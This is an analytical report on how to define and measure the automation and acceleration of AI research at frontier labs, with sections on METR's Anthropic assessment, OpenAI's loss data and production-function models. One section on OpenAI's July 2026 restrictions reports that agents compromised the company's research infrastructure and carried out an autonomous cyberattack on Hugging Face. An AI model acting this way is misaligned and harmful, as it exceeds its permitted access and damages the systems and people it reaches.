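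Two further metrics measure how much authority AI has. For the first, a laboratory would ask staff after each major decision, such as launching a large training run, what part AI had played. AI might have supplied an analysis, drafted the options or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. For the second, the laboratory would keep a list of the actions its AI systems may take and the human approval each one needs. A laboratory where AI wrote 95% of the code but could launch nothing without approval would score low on this metric. One with far less AI-written code might score higher because it lets agents start expensive experiments without approval. The list can overstate human control, though, if people approve every request without reading it.

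Chan and colleagues also want laboratories to track how many defects are found in AI's work, and how this number varies with the amount of human review. This would help show whether a laboratory has stopped checking the work because it is reliable or because there is too much of it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

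Most of these numbers would have to come from the companies, which might understate automation to avoid regulation or overstate it to impress investors. METR (2026) warns that accounts of AI's contributions to research favour successes, and that the size of those contributions relative to human effort is hard to judge. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the figures, and that companies report the most sensitive ones confidentially to governments.

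### Growing headcount

A company may keep hiring even if AI writes most of its code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. It had tripled in size in a year, and its number of technical jobs was still growing, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the employment study.

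AI can replace hires even while a laboratory's staff grows. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers and would need 400 next year without AI, but only 300 with it. Its engineering staff triples, and AI still replaces 100 hires. Chan and colleagues expect something like this before full automation. As long as some essential tasks still need people, AI can make each person more valuable, so a company may want more of them.

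The better evidence of substitution at Anthropic is in its hiring. Since early 2025, junior employees' share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said that they had hired fewer people because of AI, 华尔街见闻 reports. The survey is stronger evidence than the shares because a fast-growing company might want more experienced staff for other reasons, while these managers specifically cited AI.

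They could still be wrong about what they would otherwise have done, and people at an AI company can easily blame AI for an unfilled vacancy. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted the study's motives and framing, at a time when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI has replaced some junior hiring at Anthropic, while the company's total demand for people has kept rising.

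### Work that nobody would have done

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude.

If so, it was delegation without substitution, because no one would otherwise have done the work. The four years measure how much work Claude did, not how much labour the company saved. Such work also inflates AI's share of the total. If engineers at a laboratory still write 200 lines of code a day and AI adds 800 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share rises from zero to 80%, even though the engineers have handed over none of their old work.

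Extra work of this kind can still lead to dependence. Once a laboratory relies on tools that only AI has ever maintained, it may be unable to run them without AI. Dependence can also develop when AI takes over work that people used to do, and OpenAI reports an early sign of this. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could improve other systems. The people who gave that help still work at OpenAI, so the company could presumably bring the sessions back, though this would become harder as their knowledge went out of date.

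### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

A laboratory can take work back from AI, as OpenAI did when it restricted its own models. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It was responding to an autonomous cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) also reported.

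On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It then required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that this increase made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the combined total fell by only about 2%.

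These figures cover experiments on the models, so they are only indirect evidence of how much research work the models were doing. Even so, the new rules limited where anyone at OpenAI could use Astra but did not make it less capable. A capability milestone that Astra had met on 6 August would still have held on 8 August, but a deployment milestone might not have if it required Astra to be working throughout the research organisation.

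So much of the computing power moved to other models within a week that OpenAI does not seem to have depended on Astra for this work. The restrictions did not test whether it could have managed without any AI. The count of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday dates from mid-August, so agents were still doing a great deal of work after the restrictions began. Anyone who followed only that total could have missed the move to other models.

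A deployment definition should specify which systems it covers and how long the arrangement must last. A laboratory might let a model launch its own experiments in June, withdraw permission in July after an accident and restore it in September. The laboratory would have reached the milestone in June if the definition requires only one day of this authority, but could not reach it before the following March if the definition requires six uninterrupted months.

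## Effect definitions: whether AI speeds up progress

An effect definition is based on how much AI speeds up the improvement of a laboratory's models. Records of merged code and agent-hours can show that the laboratory has handed work to AI, but not that its models are improving any faster. Anyone who writes an effect definition has to choose what to measure, what baseline to compare it with, and how much of the difference to credit to AI. Depending on these choices, the same year at the same laboratory can count as a large acceleration, a small one or none at all.

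### What to measure

The narrowest measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency. AI that helps only with algorithms has a smaller effect on overall capability, because capability also depends on the supply of chips. Suppose a laboratory's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow tenfold over two years, giving two tenfold gains in effective compute. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows a hundredfold and effective compute a thousandfold. That is three tenfold gains instead of two, so overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast. To double overall progress, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace of progress would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and researchers' labour to speed up by more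 than that.

Most measurements of overall capability rely on test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For models without this ability, the rate was 6 points a year.

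Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It describes the model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Loss therefore does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it can miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale. That 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

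Capability tests can also give conflicting results. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, three of its four measures showed one. On the fourth, a coding test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the results best, meaning no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A measured acceleration may therefore apply only to the kinds of work that laboratories train their models to do.

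### Which pace to compare it with

Observed acceleration, with its baseline in the past, differs from the progress multiplier whenever progress would have become easier or harder anyway.

Imagine a laboratory where 120 researchers make 12 improvements to the algorithms in the first year, so each improvement takes ten researcher-years of work. The easy ideas then run out, and each later improvement takes more work. But AI becomes more helpful, by just enough that the laboratory still makes 12 improvements a year.

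| Year | Researcher-years per improvement, without AI | Improvements without AI | Improvements with AI | Observed acceleration since year 1 | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

The laboratory's pace has not changed since the first year, but by the fourth year it would make only half as many improvements without AI. It has therefore reached an effect milestone of "twice as fast as without AI" but not one of "twice as fast as in year 1", and its output shows no sign of approaching the second.

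The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that in the second year someone discovers a training method that makes improvements much easier to find, and the laboratory would make 24 of them with or without AI. The observed acceleration is 2 and the multiplier is 1. As long as AI contributed little in the earlier period, a simple equation connects the two:

observed acceleration = progress multiplier × (present pace without AI ÷ earlier pace)

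In the fourth year of the table, this is 2 × (6 ÷ 12) = 1. For the new training method, it is 1 × (24 ÷ 12) = 2.

Randomised trials can estimate a small part of how fast progress would now be without AI by having some people work without it, but such trials have become harder to run. METR's first trial, which used data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with the second trial, which began in August 2025. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these were the people AI helped most, the trial would underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Even without these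 problems, the trial would have measured only time saved on tasks, so METR had to look inside a laboratory to find out whether its models were improving faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a laboratory's progress. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

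The scores included those of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try these models itself. It therefore relied on the company's records and staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic did let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

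METR's main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

After weighing all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

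METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

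Much of METR's case is not public because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

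Anthropic's reports show how much such redactions can matter. According to Brinsa, the company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had already passed that level. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

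### Has Anthropic's pace really doubled?

The estimate of 1.9 depends on treating index points as equal steps. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140, because the scale depends on assumptions about how hard the tasks are. If the index stretches the upper part of the range, steady progress will look like acceleration.

METR tested this by varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and the narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range therefore better shows how much the benchmarks alone can establish. Even 1.1 is an acceleration, though one that would hardly matter. The best models are also approaching perfect scores on more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves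 less room to measure further gains.

The estimate also depends on whose models METR includes, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, part of the apparent doubling comes from a baseline that was too low. METR acknowledges a similar problem with the period it chose, since progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025.

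The apparent acceleration could also be a single jump, but the unreleased models make that much less plausible. Anthropic's Mythos model was far better than its predecessors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

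The jump may still account for part of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Someone predicting next year's progress would want the slope without the jump, because such a jump may not happen again. A definition that requires a *sustained* acceleration would have to specify how to treat such jumps.

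METR's measure also favours tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR limits its main conclusion to such tasks and is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability. This seriously limits the measure's use for predicting when AI will take over choosing research questions. It matters less for the narrower claim that something at Anthropic has sped up, since the company was presumably trying to improve its models at these tasks in both periods.

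The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, but the case for a doubling relies partly on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Training compute grew throughout the period, but growth by the same factor every year contributes the same amount to progress every year, so training compute could have accelerated progress only if its growth had sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A rapid increase in compute for experiments could also have sped up research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) believes that the growth of compute in general did not accelerate and only the supply of research labour did.

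A better rival explanation is that reinforcement learning started to produce gains. After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist compared Anthropic's record with OpenAI's in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of short posts. Each company's progress on the ordinary Epoch index has sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's sped up in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, which were still too weak in 2024. Large-scale training of reasoning models might therefore explain both accelerations, with Anthropic reaching that stage a year later.

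Epoch AI provides some support for the first half of this argument. It found that the best index scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were becoming important. Progress can evidently become almost twice as fast without much help from AI.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure concerns the acceleration in October 2026. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, while AI is probably the main reason it has *stayed* high. This could happen if the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out during the year and AI made up for them, much as in the table above. Index scores would follow the same straight line before and after the change of cause, so they could not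 be used to distinguish METR's account from nostalgebraist's. METR's reasons for preferring its own account are redacted.

Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the faster pace but doubts AI's role has to believe that progress has become easier. Davidson thinks this explains some of the acceleration, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The 80% guess is therefore the expert judgement of people who saw the private evidence, and outsiders have little basis for a more precise figure.

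Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined METR's two estimates, a pace about twice the historical rate and an AI share of about 80%, into an attributable acceleration of about 1.7. The result helped persuade them to bring their forecasts forward. There is more than one way to do the calculation. One is to treat the acceleration as an amount added to the old pace and credit AI with 80% of that amount. With the benchmark estimate of 1.9, this gives:

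1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

With METR's rounder figure of 2, the same calculation gives 1.8. One can also treat AI and the other causes as factors whose product is the total acceleration, with AI accounting for 80% of its logarithm. A doubling then gives an AI factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.

The two methods give similar results but can imply different progress multipliers. The addition method starts with the old pace of 1, then adds 0.72 for AI and 0.18 for the other causes, giving 1.9. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so the multiplier is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. In the multiplication method, the multiplier is the AI factor itself, 1.74. If a milestone required AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, it would be met only under the multiplication method.

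METR's uncertainty affects the result more than the choice of method does. If AI's share stays at 80% and the calculation uses addition, an overall acceleration of 1.3 gives an attributable acceleration of 1.24, while an overall acceleration of 3 gives 2.6. If AI caused only half of a doubling, the attributable acceleration is 1.5. The estimate of 1.7 is a reasonable central value, but the effect could still be modest or very large.

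Whatever the exact figure, AI had this effect without replacing researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. Anthropic may therefore have met an effect milestone of 1.5 before its models met any of the more demanding capability milestones.

### OpenAI's training loss

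In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic had made the opposite choice in a similar conflict when it redacted METR's evidence, though in December it published its own loss curve.

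METR staff analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The lines fit best with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

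This is a much larger observed acceleration than the one at Anthropic, but the two numbers are not comparable. The loss figures measure how well models predict OpenAI's code before they undergo reinforcement learning, while AECI measures how well finished models do on tests. A sevenfold change in one need not correspond to a sevenfold change in the other. The ratio also depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before the break, the same recent rate would be only about a threefold acceleration.

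The earlier period may well have been unusually slow. Another forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power it had previously been unable to use. Larger training runs followed over the next five or six months. Loss would then have dropped sharply even if AI had contributed nothing.

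gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation any other has to beat. That seems right. It accounts for both the slow years and the date of the break, using events that OpenAI's own president described. AI assistance could have helped as well, since OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily by then, but the loss record contains no information about who or what produced each improvement. Pachocki's own forecast of a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, is for 2027 at the earliest, as Lorica reports.

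Because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the spread of reasoning models cannot directly explain this break, though it might explain Anthropic's. The change was in how OpenAI pretrains its models or in how much computing power it uses to do so.

Later models should help test gw's account. A backlog can be used only once, so if loss is still falling at the new rate at the end of 2027, OpenAI must have found another source of progress, which could be AI or larger training runs. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need to publish each model's training compute alongside its loss, and estimate how much of the improvement not explained by compute its researchers could have achieved without AI.

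## How automated tasks translate into faster progress

Another way to estimate AI's effect on progress is to start with the tasks it does. If AI does some of the researchers' tasks, the researchers get more done and improve their algorithms faster, and better algorithms raise the overall capability of the models. Each step has a formula for estimating the gain, which usually shrinks from one step to the next. AI that does most research tasks ten times as fast as people might therefore speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

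### From task share to researcher uplift

Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80% of researchers' working time, and does them ten times as fast. A project that took 100 hours now needs 20 hours for the tasks people still do and 8 hours for the rest. The total is 28 hours, so the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used this reasoning in the 1960s to show the limits of adding more processors to a computer:

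speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − share) + share ÷ speed on that share)

If a project takes 100 hours and AI instantly does the tasks that account for 80 of them, the other 20 hours remain, so the project can go at most five times as fast.

| Share of working time that AI takes over | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
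| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI does half the work, research moves at nearly the same pace whether AI is ten or a hundred times as fast as people, but the difference is large when AI does 99% of the work. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than their share of working time suggests, provided that AI is already very fast at everything else.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever AI speeds up. For the engineer in the earlier example, who split the day between documents and code, Amdahl's law gives the lower uplift of 1.33. That figure is right if the engineer does the same work as before and stops early. If the engineer works the full day and writes eight code changes instead of four, the gain depends on how much the four extra code changes are worth without any extra documents.

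### Substitutes and complements

Economists would ask whether code and documents are complements or substitutes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, compares complements to left and right shoes, and substitutes to butter and margarine. Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, but extra margarine is nearly as good as extra butter. The elasticity of substitution measures where two things fall between these extremes. It is zero for shoes and rises as one thing becomes a better replacement for the other.

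A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity is exactly 1. For a researcher who used to spend half the time coding, it is:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code doubles and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.5, or 1.41. Each extra piece of code helps, but less than the one before. For the engineer, 1.41 lies between the 1.33 from doing the same work sooner and the 1.5 from counting every extra code change at full value.

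The constant-elasticity function, usually called CES, allows any elasticity. If AI speeds up one part of the work and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the uplift is:

uplift = (share × speed^(σ − 1) + (1 − share))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, and the share is the fraction of time this part of the work took before AI. When σ is zero, more of one part of the job can't make up for less of another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas.

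The uplift depends heavily on the elasticity, so the task share and AI's speed are not enough to calculate it. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the uplift is 3.6 with an elasticity of zero, 4.9 with 0.5, 6.3 with 1 and 8.2 with 2. The last two exceed Amdahl's limit of five because researchers can shift their time towards the work that AI has sped up.

### Kwa's calculation from eightfold code

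In July 2026 Kwa found a way to get around much of this problem by starting from how much code people produced instead of how fast they coded. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in merged code per person. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which was about the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If AI helped with nothing else, Cobb-Douglas gives:

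researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Uplift here means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast, including thinking, reading and meetings.

The striking part of the result is how little it depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eightfold code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
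| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers have little use for extra code, so they move most of their time to other work as AI speeds up coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of their time. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code, but the extra code is worth more. These differences almost cancel out, so eight times as much code implies a similar gain in research progress in both cases.

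They cancel so neatly partly by luck. The elasticity matters least when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight. At a thirtyfold rise, the same equations give an uplift of about 3.5 with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 7.0 with an elasticity of 1.5. Kwa's method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

The eightfold figure is also evidence about the elasticity. If code and other work were perfect complements and each took half the time, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output of both, so eight times the code would be impossible. Kwa thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and to take up less than 17% of researchers' time. This inference assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research. A sceptic could maintain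 that the elasticity is lower and conclude that researchers write too much code.

### What the extra code is worth

AI speeds up some coding much more than other coding. Kwa's more detailed model separates low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, from high-stakes code, such as that for a large training run. If each takes half the coding time, an eightfold rise in code could come from a 22.6-fold speed-up of the low-stakes code and only a 2.8-fold speed-up of the high-stakes code. The uplift is then 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the mixtures Kwa finds plausible.

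AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed some tasks with AI and some without added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 and the uplift in the more detailed model to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordy code explains much more than this. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, so wordiness can't explain most of the later growth unless newer models are much wordier than older ones.

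Some of the new code may do something new that is barely worth doing. Kwa's colleagues have redone a whole project's statistics for a single sanity check and built diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, which they would not have done by hand. Their choice to spend time on such code suggests that it has some value, though Kwa acknowledges that people may also write code because they enjoy it. If AI makes the code 25 times as fast to write, it could be worth their time even if it had only 4% of the value of their usual code.

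Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems could undermine the result. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and only about half of it is worth much, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Cobb-Douglas then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush adds that much of the new code could come from people who work on products, in which case the average would overstate how much research has sped up.

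After weighing these objections, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5. The uplift could also be higher, since the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Rush's objection seems strong enough that the uplift could be below two, but the eightfold figure would be hard to explain if AI were hardly helping.

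METR (2026) surveyed AI users and tried to separate value from speed, defining value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. But people can misjudge both. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down.

Measuring progress on a fixed task avoids a problem with counting lines of code, which gives credit for wordy or unnecessary code. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models,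 it does not measure the uplift over working without AI. It also covered only one task, on which participants could easily measure their success.

### From researcher uplift to algorithmic progress

Better algorithms also require experiments, which use chips as well as researchers' time. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing an experiment that then runs for five days. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 5.2 days instead of 7, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The researcher could use the time saved to prepare other experiments, but that helps only if there are enough chips to run them.

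Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on how much AI could speed up progress. One said there was already a backlog of jobs, so a great deal of extra thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up.

A Cobb-Douglas function can also describe how research labour and experimental compute combine. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the following version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

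pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. For Kwa's uplift of 2.83, with the same compute as before:

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

An eightfold rise in code therefore leads to algorithmic progress that is about 1.8 times as fast.

The exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's judgement, and values of 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible. Kwa's uplift makes algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast with 0.7. The labour uplift needed to double the pace of algorithmic progress varies even more, from 2.7 with an exponent of 0.7 to 10 with 0.3.

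A Cobb-Douglas function may also be the wrong choice. It sets no upper limit on the pace, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If labour and compute are stronger complements, there is a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research. As a comparison, Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The following table shows what that elasticity would mean for algorithmic progress if labour keeps a weight of 0.55 and compute stays the same:

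| Researcher uplift | Pace with an elasticity of 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Pace with an elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 |

At Kwa's level of uplift the two columns are almost the same, so present data can hardly distinguish them. At a hundredfold uplift, one gives nearly three times the pace of the other. A Cobb-Douglas function fitted to today's laboratories could therefore be roughly right about this year but badly wrong about a laboratory with far more capable AI. For this reason, Greenblatt limits the formula to increases of less than about thirtyfold.

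The pace that METR measured at Anthropic gives a little evidence about how much compute limits the speed-up. Davidson takes it as a reason to reject the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would limit the speed-up only at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some algorithms might also be discoverable only in larger training runs, and extra labour could not replace those runs.

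In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. Greenblatt's exponents help explain the lower figure, because they imply that labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, when labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor. Any contribution from hiring or easier progress reduces AI's share further.

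Tadepalli's argument holds only if experimental compute has grown faster than it used to, and Davidson does not believe it has. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive, one could also credit AI with the gain from those chips. An effect definition should therefore specify whether the world without AI includes them.

Growth in compute can also speed up research, but that part of the speedup doesn't count as AI's contribution. Kwa gives the example of a laboratory whose compute grows eightfold in two years while its researcher uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would then be 5.1 times as fast as at the start, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI would account for only a factor of 2 in that speedup.

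### From algorithms to overall capability

The last step brings in training compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If only the algorithms speed up:

pace of overall progress = ⅔ × pace of algorithmic progress + ⅓

For the algorithmic pace of 1.77 from Kwa's calculation, this gives 1.5. The table below follows three examples through the whole chain, using Amdahl's law for the first step where the example starts with a task share:

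| | 80% of tasks, 10 times as fast | 80% of tasks, instantly | Eightfold code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

On these assumptions, AI that did 80% of research tasks instantly would not quite double the pace of overall progress. The result is sensitive to the first step. If AI instead speeds up 80% of the tasks tenfold, and those tasks and the rest combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, the researcher uplift is 6.3 and overall progress is 2.2 times as fast.

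The chain also shows why a speed-up of overall progress is a much bigger claim than an equal speed-up of employees. Lifland and colleagues stress this difference when discussing their estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic. With Greenblatt's numbers, making employees 1.7 times as productive would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, and AI would have to make them 3.7 times as productive for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

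### Cotra's calculation in reverse

In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra worked backwards, asking how much AI must have sped up the researchers if it had doubled the pace of overall progress.

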